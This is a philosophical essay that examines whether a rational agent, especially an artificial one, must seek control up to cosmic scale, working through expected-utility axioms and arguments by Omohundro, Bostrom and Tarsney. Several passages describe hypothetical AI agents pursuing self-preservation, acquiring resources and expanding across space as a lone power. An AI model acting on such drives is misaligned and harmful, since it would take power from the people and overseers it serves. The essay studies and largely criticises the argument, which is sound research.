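# The expected-value argument for cosmic control: must a rational agent seek ever more control?

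## Stating the argument so that it can be checked

The expected-value argument for cosmic control concerns how far a rational agent would go to gain the means to its ends. An "agent" here is anything that chooses actions based on its goals and beliefs, such as a person, a firm or a machine. The first premise is that a rational agent, whatever its goals, picks the action with the best results on average, giving likely results more weight than unlikely ones. The second is that an agent with more money, energy, information or authority can bring about better results than an agent with less. The conclusion is that a rational agent tries to get more of these things, and has the same reason to continue after each gain, until there is nothing left in the universe to get.

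The literature has no settled name for the argument, so the name used here is a description. The argument's parts come from economics, philosophy and research on artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the discussion concerns artificial agents, because their designers might give them almost any goal.

People do argue in this simple form. One participant in an online discussion of goal-directed systems reasoned that expected value favours controlling more resources, because resources protect the agent's plans against surprises and improve the best result it can achieve, but made an exception for agents whose goals have an easily reached maximum. Another participant, in a different discussion, held that an agent with any values at all will prefer to have the greatest possible ability to control itself and the world. That writer could think of one exception, an agent with an overwhelming wish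 to limit its dealings with the world. Both writers go from "control helps" to "more and more control" with very little argument in between.

### The basic terms

Suppose Ana wants to be at her sister's wedding on Saturday, in a town two hundred kilometres away. She wants this for its own sake, so being there is a *final goal*. She also wants a train ticket, but only because it would help her get there, so getting the ticket is an *instrumental goal*.

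No way of travelling is certain to get Ana to the ceremony. If she takes the coach, she has a 50% chance of seeing it, a 40% chance of arriving only for the dinner and a 10% chance of missing everything. Decision theorists call a list of possible outcomes, with a probability for each, a *lottery*, even when nobody is gambling.

A *utility function* assigns numbers to the outcomes. Suppose the ceremony gets 1, the dinner 0.6 and missing everything 0. The 0.6 means that Ana would be equally content with the dinner for certain and with a gamble that gave her a 60% chance of the ceremony and a 40% chance of missing everything. The numbers therefore represent her preferences between lotteries as well as her ranking of the outcomes. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. For the coach it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.74.

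The train is more reliable. It gives Ana an 80% chance of the ceremony, 10% of the dinner and 10% of nothing, for an expected utility of 0.86. A hired car gives her 90%, 5% and 5%, which comes to 0.93.

*Control* is the range of lotteries that an agent can bring about by its choices; much of the literature calls this "power". If Ana can afford only the coach, her best lottery is worth 0.74 to her. If she can also afford the train, her best is worth 0.86, and if she can afford the car as well, 0.93. Hitchhiking might give her a 30% chance of the ceremony, a 30% chance of the dinner and a 40% chance of nothing, which is worth 0.48. Adding that option widens her range but leaves her best at 0.93, because she can ignore it.

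Tarsney (2025) formalises this way of thinking in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He represents an agent's situation as a decision tree, a diagram in which some branchings are choices and others are chance events with fixed probabilities. A strategy fixes what the agent does at every choice, and each strategy yields one lottery over the final outcomes. The tree therefore gives the agent a set of lotteries to choose from. An agent that maximises expected utility values a position at the expected utility of the best lottery available there, and that value is all it needs to decide whether to move there.

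### The argument in numbered premises

With these terms the argument has five premises.

1. A rational agent maximises expected utility: it chooses a lottery whose expected utility is at least as great as that of any other lottery open to it.
2. More control never lowers, and usually raises, the highest expected utility that an agent can reach.
3. Premise 2 holds for nearly all final goals.
4. The gain in expected utility from more control exceeds the cost of getting it.
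5. Premise 4 stays true at every scale, from a single room to the reachable universe.

Therefore a rational agent seeks control up to the cosmic scale.

The conclusion follows by repeating one step. At any level of control, the agent can stop or seek more. Seeking more has the higher expected utility (premises 2 to 4), so the agent seeks more (premise 1). It then faces the same choice at the next level (premise 5).

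An agent needs more than "never lowers" to have a reason to seek control. Ana has no reason to spend even a penny on an option that adds nothing, such as hitchhiking. The argument therefore needs an actual gain at each step, and "usually" allows steps without one. "Nearly all" also limits the conclusion. If a few final goals are exceptions, the premises support a conclusion about nearly all rational agents, but not the stronger claim that rationality as such demands the pursuit of control.

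The cost in premise 4 is broad. Suppose Ana has already paid for the train, and the hire charge for the car is equivalent to 0.1 on her scale. The car is then worth 0.83 to her (0.93 − 0.1), so the train is better at 0.86, though the car would be the best choice if it were free. Cost must also include whatever else she could have done with the same time and money. Seeking more control therefore has to be better than every other use of the effort, not just better than doing nothing.

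The five premises also need different kinds of evidence. Once the terms are defined, a proof can settle whether more control can lower the best available expected utility. Whether the gain exceeds what the agent gives up to get it depends on prices, distances and rivals. Premise 1 is a claim about rationality, which Tarsney adopts for his own proofs but calls "undeniably a substantive assumption". He adds that it is compatible with any ranking of outcomes, so it leaves the content of an agent's final goals entirely open. It fixes the meaning of *instrumental rationality*, that is, rationality in choosing means to given ends.

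### What each source contributed

Premise 1 has its mathematical background in the work of the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they set out conditions on preferences between lotteries under which a person chooses as though maximising the expectation of some utility function. They were studying economic behaviour such as exchange, monopoly and competition among a few sellers. They explain that measuring utility was not among their main aims, and that they assumed for simplicity that everyone in the economy was after money. Their conditions don't require a rational agent to want money or control, so a hermit who wants only quiet can satisfy them.

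The link from expected utility to resources is largely the work of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In a talk in San Francisco (Omohundro 2007, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*), he proposed using the economists' theory to predict what self-improving machines would do. He argued that such machines would remove their own irrationalities, because an irrational system wastes resources by its own standards, and would therefore end up maximising expected utility. He observed that anything an agent does, whether physical work or computation, takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work), and that more of these is better for almost any goal. From this he derived four tendencies: to use resources efficiently, to preserve oneself, to acquire more resources, and to find new ways of raising one's utility.

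The following year, in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) called the tendencies "drives" and defined them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) stated the reasoning in a few sentences and took it to its furthest conclusion, using his standard illustration of a chess machine. A robot built to win as many games as possible against good players would benefit from more computing power and from money for chess books and tutors. Resources in general would help it, and most resources are in space, so it would have a motive to explore space and reach each region before anyone else.

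This is nearly the whole argument, but it lacks premises 4 and 5. Omohundro gives reasons why more resources would help the robot and says little about when acquiring more would stop being worthwhile. His example also makes the conclusion easier to reach, because a robot that wants *as many wins as possible* can always use another computer, whereas Ana has what she wanted once she is at the wedding. Omohundro did qualify his claims. In the 2007 talk he said that agents whose top-level goals contradict a drive need not follow it, though this leaves them economically worse off. He also considered giving machines goals with built-in limits on resource use, but expected the pressure to acquire more to persist even then. And he tied the chess machine's interest in spaceships to a long time horizon.

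The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, *instrumental convergence*. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, and he infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. He discusses self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked Omohundro's word "drive", which suggests an inner urge. He points out that filing a tax return is a fairly convergent instrumental goal for people today, though nobody has a drive to do it.

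Bostrom's discussion of resources comes closest in this literature to defending premises 4 and 5. With mature technology, he argues, an agent could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, such as more computation, more lives, backups or defences. Acquiring these resources would also become easier. An agent able to build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself, could colonise a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Expansion might then be worthwhile even if the extra resources had only marginal value.

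Bostrom also applies this to agents with small ambitions. A superintelligence (an agent far more capable than any human) that cared only about its home planet could still use distant matter to work out better plans for the planet and to guard it. One that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check would bring less benefit than the one before, but any benefit is reason enough if the agent gives up nothing by checking. Bostrom thinks the likely result is a sphere of settlement that grows at some fraction of the speed of light until the accelerating expansion of the universe carries everything else out of reach.

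Bostrom limits his claim about unlimited acquisition to a *singleton*, an agent with no significant rivals or opposition, and to "an extremely wide range" of final goals, not all of them. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack an easy way to expand or that have rivals of similar power, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken the available resources. If a superintelligence is unsure whether it has powerful rivals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons in ways that Bostrom says nobody yet fully understands. The 32-paperclip example assumes that there is no relevant downside and that no other action has a higher expected utility. If probes require substantial resources and the agent has rivals, Bostrom's paper no longer supports premises 4 and 5.

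Neither author frames the matter mainly in terms of control. Tarsney notes that power plays little explicit role in their 2008 and 2012 papers, and that later researchers made it the central example of a convergent instrumental goal. This extension is natural, since money, matter and knowledge are useful to an agent largely because they widen what it can bring about. But it moves from a list of useful things to a general claim about the range of an agent's options, which is harder to defend.

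### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

Much of the disagreement about the argument comes from treating different conclusions as one.

The mildest claim is that control is useful. If an agent gains more control without giving anything up, and nothing else changes, it can do at least as well as before and usually better. A driving licence is useful in this sense to nearly everyone who needs to travel. The claim rests only on premises 2 and 3, and its truth does not depend on whether anyone wants a licence.

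A further claim is that a rational agent has some reason to seek control. This claim uses Premise 1, which connects what would raise an agent's expected utility with what the agent has reason to do. Other reasons can outweigh a reason of this sort. Ana has some reason to learn to drive before Saturday, but better reasons to buy a train ticket and spend the week at work. Omohundro's drives fit this claim, since he defines a drive as a tendency that is present unless something counteracts it, which allows for many things to counteract it.

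The cosmic argument concludes that a rational agent will seek as much control as possible. This is both a judgement reached after weighing all the considerations and a prediction about behaviour. The judgement requires all five premises, and the prediction also requires that the agent is in fact rational and sees its opportunities. The equivalent for Ana would be a plan to acquire every class of licence, then a fleet of cars, then the railway. Her first licence is useful, but its usefulness doesn't commit her to acquiring the railway.

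Grace (2021) makes a similar distinction in a related debate. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, she argues that inconsistent preferences are wasteful, which gives agents and their makers an incentive to remove them. But she warns that having an incentive, other things being equal, does not establish that they will do so, because nobody knows how strong the incentive is. The same holds for control. Bostrom's definition moves from what is useful to what agents are "likely" to pursue, and how likely they are to pursue it depends on how often other considerations outweigh its usefulness.

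### The order of the checks

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is the natural place to start, because it is much of the reason the argument seems mathematically necessary. If the theorem concerns only the consistency of preferences between lotteries, it can support at most premise 1, not the other four.

The next claim is that more control does no harm, which needs an exact definition of control and then a proof. A counterexample would be an agent that does worse, by its own standards, because it has more options. This would undermine even the mild conclusion that control is useful, along with the stronger conclusions that depend on it.

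Proving the argument for one agent would not settle whether it holds for agents whose goals nobody knows. If the usefulness of control varied greatly with final goals, instrumental convergence would hold for some agents and be a poor guide to the rest. Philosophers disagree on this point. Tarsney reports that Dmitri Gallow accepts some convergent instrumental goals but doubts that power is one of them, and that David Thorstad finds the existing formal arguments inadequate. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains some truth but may have little predictive use, except for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power.

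The next premise is that the gain from more control outweighs the drawbacks of seeking it, including what the agent loses when others resist, retaliate or get there first. If the drawbacks are greater, the agent still has a reason to seek control but is right not to act on it. A separate premise is that the gain continues to outweigh the drawbacks however much control the agent already has. This may be true for the first thousand steps and false for the next, in which case the agent would gather control up to some point and stop. It might stop at a house or at a continent, so refuting the cosmic conclusion need not be reassuring.

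The remaining checks concern premise 1. Its best-known defence is that an agent with the wrong sort of preferences is open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together guarantee it a loss. If some agents can avoid such losses without maximising expected utility, the defence fails and the premise needs other support.

Premise 1 could be a definition or a claim about what good reasoning requires. If "rational" means "maximises expected utility", the premise is true by definition, but the conclusion then covers only agents that fit the definition, and it remains to be shown that any actual person or machine does. If the premise is a claim about good reasoning, other theories compete with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental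 rationality and lists four challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that no common scale can compare, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. Someone persuaded by one of these could accept that control is useful, easy to acquire and available without limit, and still deny that a rational agent must seek all of it.

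## Checking what the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supplies

Premise 1 is that a rational agent maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives four conditions, or axioms, under which an agent chooses as though it were maximising expected utility. All four concern preferences between lotteries, and none mentions money, energy or control.

### The four axioms

Some notation makes the axioms exact. A ≽ B means that the agent likes lottery A at least as much as lottery B, and A ≻ B means that it likes A more. A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize. If p is a probability, pA + (1 − p)B is the lottery that leads to A with probability p and to B otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, states the axioms in this form:

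1. *Completeness.* For any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. The agent can compare any two lotteries.
2. *Transitivity.* If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The agent's preferences do not run in a circle.
3. *Continuity.* If A ≻ B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1 − p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1 − q)C. The agent will give up B and risk C if the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B if the risk of C is high enough.
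4. *Independence.* If A ≻ B, then pA + (1 − p)C ≻ pB + (1 − p)C for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. Adding the same chance of C to both sides leaves the preference as it was.

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives the example of an agent who has to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, the agent must have one, because it will do something when the choice comes. But if a preference is a judgement about which option is better, the agent may not have one. Continuity is also disputed, since many people think that no probability of death, however small, is worth accepting for $10. Yet the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, even though crossing carries a tiny risk of death.

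The best-known counterexample is to independence and comes from the economist Maurice Allais. A person draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, they can take $2,400 for certain or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the person chooses between $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 and $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second.

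No utility function fits both choices. In each choice, tickets 35 to 100 contribute the same amount to both options, so they cancel. If $0 has a utility of 0, the first choice then implies that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second implies the reverse. People who choose this way don't seem obviously irrational. Whether they are depends in large part on the money-pump arguments, which are separate from the theorem.

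The theorem takes the axioms as its starting point. Suppose there are finitely many outcomes, and the agent has preferences over every lottery that one can make from them. Its preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a number to each outcome, such that

L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M).

Here EU(L) is the expected utility of L. For a lottery that gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on, it equals p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ). This version of the theorem assumes a finite list of outcomes, which always has a best and a worst member. It therefore does not cover utility without an upper limit, which matters at the cosmic scale.

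The theorem also assumes that the probabilities are fixed in advance, as in a fair draw, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only her own estimate of the weather. The statistician Leonard Savage later proved a similar theorem for cases like hers, in which the agent's preferences reveal its degrees of belief as well as its utilities.

### Building a utility function from choices

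Suppose Ben's employer might give him two weeks off (A), one week (B) or none (C), and he prefers more time off to less. He can exchange a guaranteed week for a gamble between two weeks and none. He refuses if the chance of two weeks is 50%, accepts if it is 90%, and is indifferent if it is 70%.

Ben is indifferent between B, the single week, and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. If we set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

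The same number also determines his preferences between more complicated lotteries. Suppose lottery L gives Ben a 20% chance of two weeks, a 50% chance of one week and a 30% chance of none, while lottery M gives him an 80% chance of one week and a 20% chance of none. Ben likes one week exactly as much as a 70% chance of two weeks and a 30% chance of none, so we can substitute that gamble for one week in both lotteries. L then becomes a 55% chance of two weeks (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) and a 45% chance of none. M becomes a 56% chance of two weeks (0.8 × 0.7) and a 44% chance of none. Ben therefore prefers M, because it gives him a slightly higher chance of two weeks.

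This is most of the proof. Completeness and transitivity put the outcomes in order, continuity ensures that each outcome has an equivalent gamble between the best and the worst, and independence lets us replace the outcome with that gamble. The rules of probability then reduce the resulting lottery over lotteries to a simple one. Ben's expected utility of 0.56 for M is the probability of two weeks off in a gamble that he likes as much as M. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation it makes sense to take.

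The scale need not run from 0 to 1. If two weeks gets 30 and no holiday gets 10, one week must get 24, which is still 70% of the way from 10 to 30. The expected utilities of L and M become 21 and 21.2, so their order stays the same. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any number b and any positive number a. The theorem therefore fixes the utility function except for its unit and zero point, which can be chosen freely, as they are for temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

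Some natural ways of talking about utility therefore have no meaning. Two weeks has three times the utility of none on the second scale only because of where that scale puts its zero. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by a million would not make him any keener on holidays. The theorem provides no common unit for two people, so we cannot compare Ben's 0.7 for a week off with Ana's 0.6 for the wedding dinner. It supplies only an order of preference and the relative distances between outcomes, so an agent that maximises expected value need not be accumulating a quantity of anything.

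### Utility is not an amount of resources

The oldest form of the theory did concern a resource, money. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, traces it to Blaise Pascal's work on dividing the stakes of an unfinished game, in which a gamble was worth its expected amount of money. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli objected that extra money brings less satisfaction the more one already has. He proposed that people should maximise the expected utility of their total wealth, with utility growing as the logarithm of wealth. Von Neumann and Morgenstern dropped the idea that everyone has the same utility function and allowed the outcomes to be anything.

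An option with more expected resources can have lower expected utility. Suppose an agent's utility function is u(x) = √x, where x is the amount of some resource, and the agent can have either 49 units for certain or an even chance of 0 or 100. The gamble has an expected amount of 50 units, but its expected utility is 5, compared with 7 for the certain 49.

| Option | Expected amount | Expected utility |
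|---|---|---|
| 49 for certain | 49 | √49 = 7 |
| Even chance of 0 or 100 | 50 | 0.5 × √0 + 0.5 × √100 = 5 |

The agent takes the 49. It would take any certain amount above 25, where √x equals 5. The difference can be large in ordinary cases too. In *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013), a person with no money gives $1 million a utility of 1,000 and $3 million a utility of 1,500. An even chance of $3 million or nothing is then worth only 750 to them, less than a certain $1 million, though the gamble's expected payout is $1.5 million.

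A maximiser of expected utility can therefore turn down the option with more expected resources. It may, for example, decline a risky bid for a much larger territory. The agent with the square-root function always prefers more resources to less, but each additional unit adds less utility than the one before. Its first 100 units raise its utility by 10, while another 100 on top of 10,000 raise it by about 0.5.

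Other agents do not even prefer more to less. Suppose a gardener wants to look after exactly ten hectares, and her utility for x hectares is −(x − 10)². Ten hectares gets 0, eleven gets −1 and twenty gets −100, so if she inherited twenty hectares, she would give ten away. She still satisfies all four axioms, because any agent that ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function does.

### What the axioms leave open

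The gardener example shows that the axioms place few constraints on an agent's final goals. If an agent assigns any numbers to the outcomes and ranks lotteries by the expectation of those numbers, its ranking satisfies the axioms. Buchak compares the axioms with the rules of logic, which can show that a person's beliefs contradict each other but not that the beliefs are well founded. She also mentions David Hume's view that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. An agent with that preference could satisfy the axioms, and so could an agent willing to be scratched to save a stranger.

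The theorem has just as little to do with an agent's means. It concerns a ranking of every possible lottery, including many that the agent's situation puts out of reach. A prisoner with one option and a ruler with a million can have the same preferences and both satisfy the axioms, and each maximises expected utility by choosing the best option available. Showing that the prisoner would rather be the ruler takes a further argument that compares their two sets of options.

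The theorem also doesn't specify how an agent values time. Its axioms apply to preferences at a single moment, and an outcome can cover a single day or the entire future of the galaxy. Economists who want to represent attitudes to time describe outcomes as streams of goods at different dates and add assumptions about how preferences treat those dates, commonly that the agent discounts later goods at a constant rate. If an agent halves the weight of a benefit for each year of delay, a benefit twenty years away has about a millionth of the weight it would have now, so the agent has almost no use for a star it could reach in a thousand years. Another agent might give all years equal weight, and both agents satisfy the axioms. Omohundro was therefore adding an assumption about his chess machine's goals when he tied its interest in spaceships to a long time horizon.

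Finally, "maximise" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech, namely choosing an option that no available option beats. It does not mean trying to keep raising a total. Once Ana is at the ceremony, she has nothing left to increase. Bales separates the claim that an agent calculates expected utilities and acts on the results from the weaker claim that it behaves as if it did. The theorem gives only the weaker claim, which leaves open what goes on inside the agent and whether it strives for anything.

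### The agent that prefers to do nothing

An extreme case shows the gap between premise 1 and the conclusion. Otto cares only about doing nothing all day, so that outcome has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0. He ranks lotteries by the probability that he does nothing, and this ranking satisfies all four axioms.

Suppose someone offers Otto control of a continent, free of charge, if he presses a button. Pressing it counts as doing something, so it has an expected utility of 0, while sitting still has an expected utility of 1. Otto therefore maximises expected utility by sitting still and turning down that control.

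The same method works for an agent that wants a particular history of its own acts. Suppose a woman wants her day to consist of rising at six, walking once round the lake and reading until dark. If we assign utility 1 to the history with exactly those acts and 0 to all others, she maximises expected utility by keeping to her routine. Bales generalises the construction to any course of action by assigning positive utility to each act the agent performs and 0 to everything else, so the agent counts as a maximiser whatever it did.

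Even behaviour that clearly seems to violate the axioms can satisfy them. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It ends up with what it started with, less three pence. Its preferences need not be circular if outcomes are distinguished by when they occur, since it may prefer a banana to an apple at the first moment, a carrot to a banana at the second and an apple to a carrot at the third.

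An indolent agent may be less harmless than Otto. Suppose Nina wants as many idle years as possible out of the next fifty. If she earns only what she needs each year, she might have to work for twenty-five of them. If she works hard for ten years and then lives on her savings, she can be idle for forty. Nina and Otto both value inactivity and satisfy the axioms, but she has a reason to gather resources and he has none, entirely because they want different things.

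One may object that Otto is a trick, because if outcomes can include anything, every agent maximises expected utility and the theory no longer separates rational from irrational conduct. A later edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* gives two replies. Some philosophers accept the result and treat the theory as a way of organising what we know about an agent's beliefs and desires, rather than as a test the agent could fail. Premise 1 is then true of Otto and everyone else, and nothing about control follows from it. Others restrict the outcomes, either to those that give a simple account of the agent's preferences as a whole or to those that differ in ways a reasonable agent could care about.

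A restriction can keep the theory from being empty, but it has to be plausible. A ban on all preferences about one's own acts would exclude Otto, but also anyone who thinks it matters that *she* not be the one to tell a lie. The theorem also requires preferences over every mixture of outcomes. If outcomes include acts, some mixtures make little sense as options, such as a coin toss that settles whether Otto has freely chosen to sit still. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for Savage's theorem. This difficulty is a reason to be careful about including acts in outcomes, but it gives little reason to think that a rational agent must care about how much matter it controls.

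Bales concludes that a prediction needs a premise about which utility functions agents are likely to have. He suggests looking for one in present methods of building AI, or in general grounds for expecting simple goals. He also says the argument would work for a utility function that covers long periods and large regions and is hard to satisfy, like the goal of Omohundro's chess machine. But the argument then depends on an assumption about goals, which no theorem about consistency can provide.

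### Whether utility describes preferences or explains them

Philosophers also disagree about what utilities are. On the view Buchak calls formalism, a utility function is just a convenient summary of an agent's preferences. On the view she calls psychological realism, utility is something real in the agent's mind, such as the strength of its desires. Some realists still define utility partly by its role in producing preferences, so a realist need not think that utility is independent of preference.

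If utility only summarizes an agent's preferences, the agent's reason for seeking control cannot be that control raises its expected utility. Ben's 0.7 describes which gambles he would accept, so it cannot also be his reason for accepting them. We can still use the summary to make predictions. For example, we can work out from Ana's preferences about the wedding that she will choose the car over the coach if both are free. But we need to know her preferences first. If we knew only that she satisfied the axioms, we could not predict whether she would leave the house.

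The formalism also makes it hard to describe the failure of preferring means that defeat one's own ends. Suppose Ana longs to see the wedding but, through some muddle, always prefers the journey more likely to make her miss it. She ranks hitchhiking above the coach, the coach above the train and the train above the car. If we reverse the sign of each of her utilities, she counts as a perfect maximiser who wants to miss the wedding. The *Decision Theory* entry presents this as a general puzzle. Expected utility theory seems to require both consistent preferences and a preference for the means to one's ends, yet surely not every consistent set of preferences serves one's true ends.

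A realist can say what is wrong with Ana, because her desires exist apart from her choices. Premise 1 then becomes a substantive requirement to choose whatever will best satisfy your desires on average, given their strength. But the theorem no longer establishes this requirement. Suppose Carl's desire for money grows in exact proportion to the amount, but he dislikes risk and always chooses as though his utility from an amount x were √x. He takes a certain 49 over an even chance of 0 or 100. His choices satisfy the axioms and maximise the expectation of √x, but they don't maximise the expected satisfaction of his desires, which is 49 for the certain amount and 50 for the gamble. The theorem guarantees that some function fits his choices, but that function need not measure how strongly he desires each amount.

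The realist therefore needs a separate argument that Carl ought to take the gamble. Buchak treats this as a real philosophical question, since "take the means to your ends" gives no clear instruction when nobody knows which act will lead to which outcome. One answer is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Even if that is right, Carl could have wanted silence or ten hectares of garden, and the same rule would then have led him to choose quite differently.

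Meacham and Weisberg (2011) distinguish a descriptive reading of decision theory, on which agents do maximise expected utility, from a normative reading, on which they ought to. Using premise 1 to predict behaviour, as the cosmic argument does, requires the descriptive reading. The theorem cannot establish that reading, since some actual agents, such as the people in Allais's example, violate its axioms.

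The normative reading is also disputed. In *Advice for the Steady*, Thoma (2017) argues that decision theorists have conflated two standards for judging an agent's choices, its preferences over whole outcomes and the more basic desires behind those preferences. She thinks the basic desires are the better standard, and concludes that instrumental rationality, judged this way, permits more than orthodox decision theory does. On her view, the orthodox requirements bind only agents that want their dispositions to choose to stay stable over time and across situations. If Thoma is right, premise 1 does not bind every agent that has goals, because it depends on a desire for stability that an agent might lack.

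## Defining control and proving that more of it does no harm

Premise 2 is that more control never lowers, and usually raises, the highest expected utility an agent can reach. The "never lowers" part has a short proof once "more control" is defined exactly using decision trees.

### From a decision tree to a set of lotteries

Suppose Ana has reached a junction town, where she has to change. There is a 50% chance that trains are running on the branch line. If they are, she can take the express and see the ceremony, or take the stopping train and arrive for the dinner. If they aren't, she can take a bus, which also gets her there for the dinner, or hitchhike, which gives her a 40% chance of seeing the ceremony and a 60% chance of missing everything.

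This tree starts with a chance event, and each of its two branches leads to a choice. A strategy must cover both choices, including the one Ana won't face, so she has four strategies. The table gives each strategy's lottery and expected utility, on the same scale as before (1, 0.6 and 0).

| If trains run | If they don't | Ceremony | Dinner | Nothing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
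| Express | Bus | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Express | Hitchhike | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Stopping train | Bus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Stopping train | Hitchhike | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Ana can also leave a choice to chance. If she plans to take the stopping train when trains run, and otherwise to toss a coin between the bus and hitchhiking, she gets a lottery halfway between the last two rows, with probabilities 0.1, 0.75 and 0.15, worth 0.55. A mix of strategies is never worth more than the best strategy in it, because its value is an average of theirs. But mixing does add lotteries to Ana's set, which contains the four in the table and every mixture of them.

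Ana's control at the junction is this whole set. For a decision tree t, let L(t) be the set of lotteries that an agent at its start can bring about, and let u(t) be the expected utility of the best lottery in that set. Every later point in the tree begins a smaller tree with its own set, so an agent's control changes as it moves and as chance events resolve.

The definition doesn't refer to what the agent wants. In everyday speech, "power" often means the ability to get what you want. In that sense, a bus to the dinner gives power only to people who want dinner. Tarsney avoids that meaning because he wants to predict the behaviour of agents whose goals nobody knows.

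In the proof, X offers more control than Y only if X offers every lottery that Y offers and at least one more. Control in this sense is therefore not a quantity. If one traveller can get only the lottery in the second row and another can get only the dinner, neither set contains the other, so the definition doesn't rank them.

### A larger set is never worth less

The result is that if L(Y) is contained in L(X), then u(X) ≥ u(Y), whatever the utility function u.

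To prove it, let m be a lottery in L(Y) with the highest expected utility there, so that EU(m) = u(Y). Such a lottery exists because a finite tree has finitely many unmixed strategies, and mixing them never does better than the best of them. Since L(X) contains everything in L(Y), it contains m, so an agent at X can get the same lottery it would have chosen at Y. The best lottery in L(X) is therefore at least as good as m, which gives u(X) ≥ EU(m) = u(Y).

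Suppose the express has no seats left. Ana can then take the stopping train if trains run, and choose between the bus and hitchhiking if they don't. Call this position X. Position Y is the same except that there is no bus, so Ana can get only the lottery (0.2, 0.5, 0.3). Y is worth 0.5 to her, as in the last row of the table. In X she can choose either that lottery or the dinner for certain, so X is worth 0.6.

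Her cousin Dan is making the same journey, but he cares far more about the ceremony than the dinner. His utilities are 1, 0.1 and 0. Y is worth 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25 to him. The dinner for certain would be worth only 0.1, so at X he ignores the bus, hitchhikes if he has to, and again has an expected utility of 0.25. Dan is indifferent between X and Y, even though X gives him more control.

Other travellers who rank the ceremony first and missing everything last differ only in how much they value the dinner. If the dinner has utility d, taking the bus guarantees d, while the lottery at Y is worth 0.2 + 0.5d. Having the bus as an option therefore helps anyone for whom d is above 0.4 and makes no difference to everyone else, so it leaves nobody worse off.

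Tarsney's inclusion result adds that if X offers a lottery that Y doesn't, X is strictly better on some utility function. With three outcomes, every possible lottery is a point in a triangle whose corners are the three certainties. Because agents can mix strategies, the set of lotteries Y offers has no holes or dents, so a straight line can separate it from any point outside it. Lotteries with equal expected utility lie along parallel lines, so some utility function ranks that outside point above everything in the set.

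The gain also does not depend on having exactly the right utilities. Ana's advantage at X is 0.1, so some advantage would remain if each of her utilities changed by less than 0.05. Tarsney uses this fact to derive a claim about agents with randomly drawn goals, but the claim needs further assumptions about how the goals are drawn.

### When every agent with a preference gains

The inclusion result gives Dan no reason to spend anything on a bus service. Tarsney therefore adds a stronger condition, that L(Y) lies in the *interior* of L(X). Every lottery available at Y must have some room around it, in every direction, within the set available at X. In the triangle, the smaller region lies inside the larger one without touching its edge. Adding the bus does not satisfy this condition, because it lets the travellers move from the lottery at Y in only one direction, towards the dinner.

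Suppose instead that position Z lets a traveller start from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and move up to five percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. Ana moves five points from missing everything to the ceremony, giving (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), which raises her expected utility from 0.5 to 0.55. The same move raises Dan's from 0.25 to 0.3. An uncle who hopes to miss the whole event, with utilities of 0, 0 and 1, moves five points the other way, which raises his from 0.3 to 0.35.

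The general proof follows the same steps. Let m be the agent's best lottery at Y. Unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, it prefers some outcome a to some outcome b. Since m lies in the interior of L(X), it gives b some positive probability, and the agent at X can move a small amount of that probability, ε, from b to a. Its expected utility then rises by ε × (u(a) − u(b)), which is positive, so u(X) > u(Y). If the agent is indifferent between all outcomes, u(X) = u(Y).

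An agent with something to gain will accept some risk to get it. Suppose that reaching Z from Y involves a probability p of missing everything. Ana should accept if (1 − p) × 0.55 is greater than 0.5, which holds when p is below about 9%. Dan should accept any p below about 17%, but he should accept no risk for the bus.

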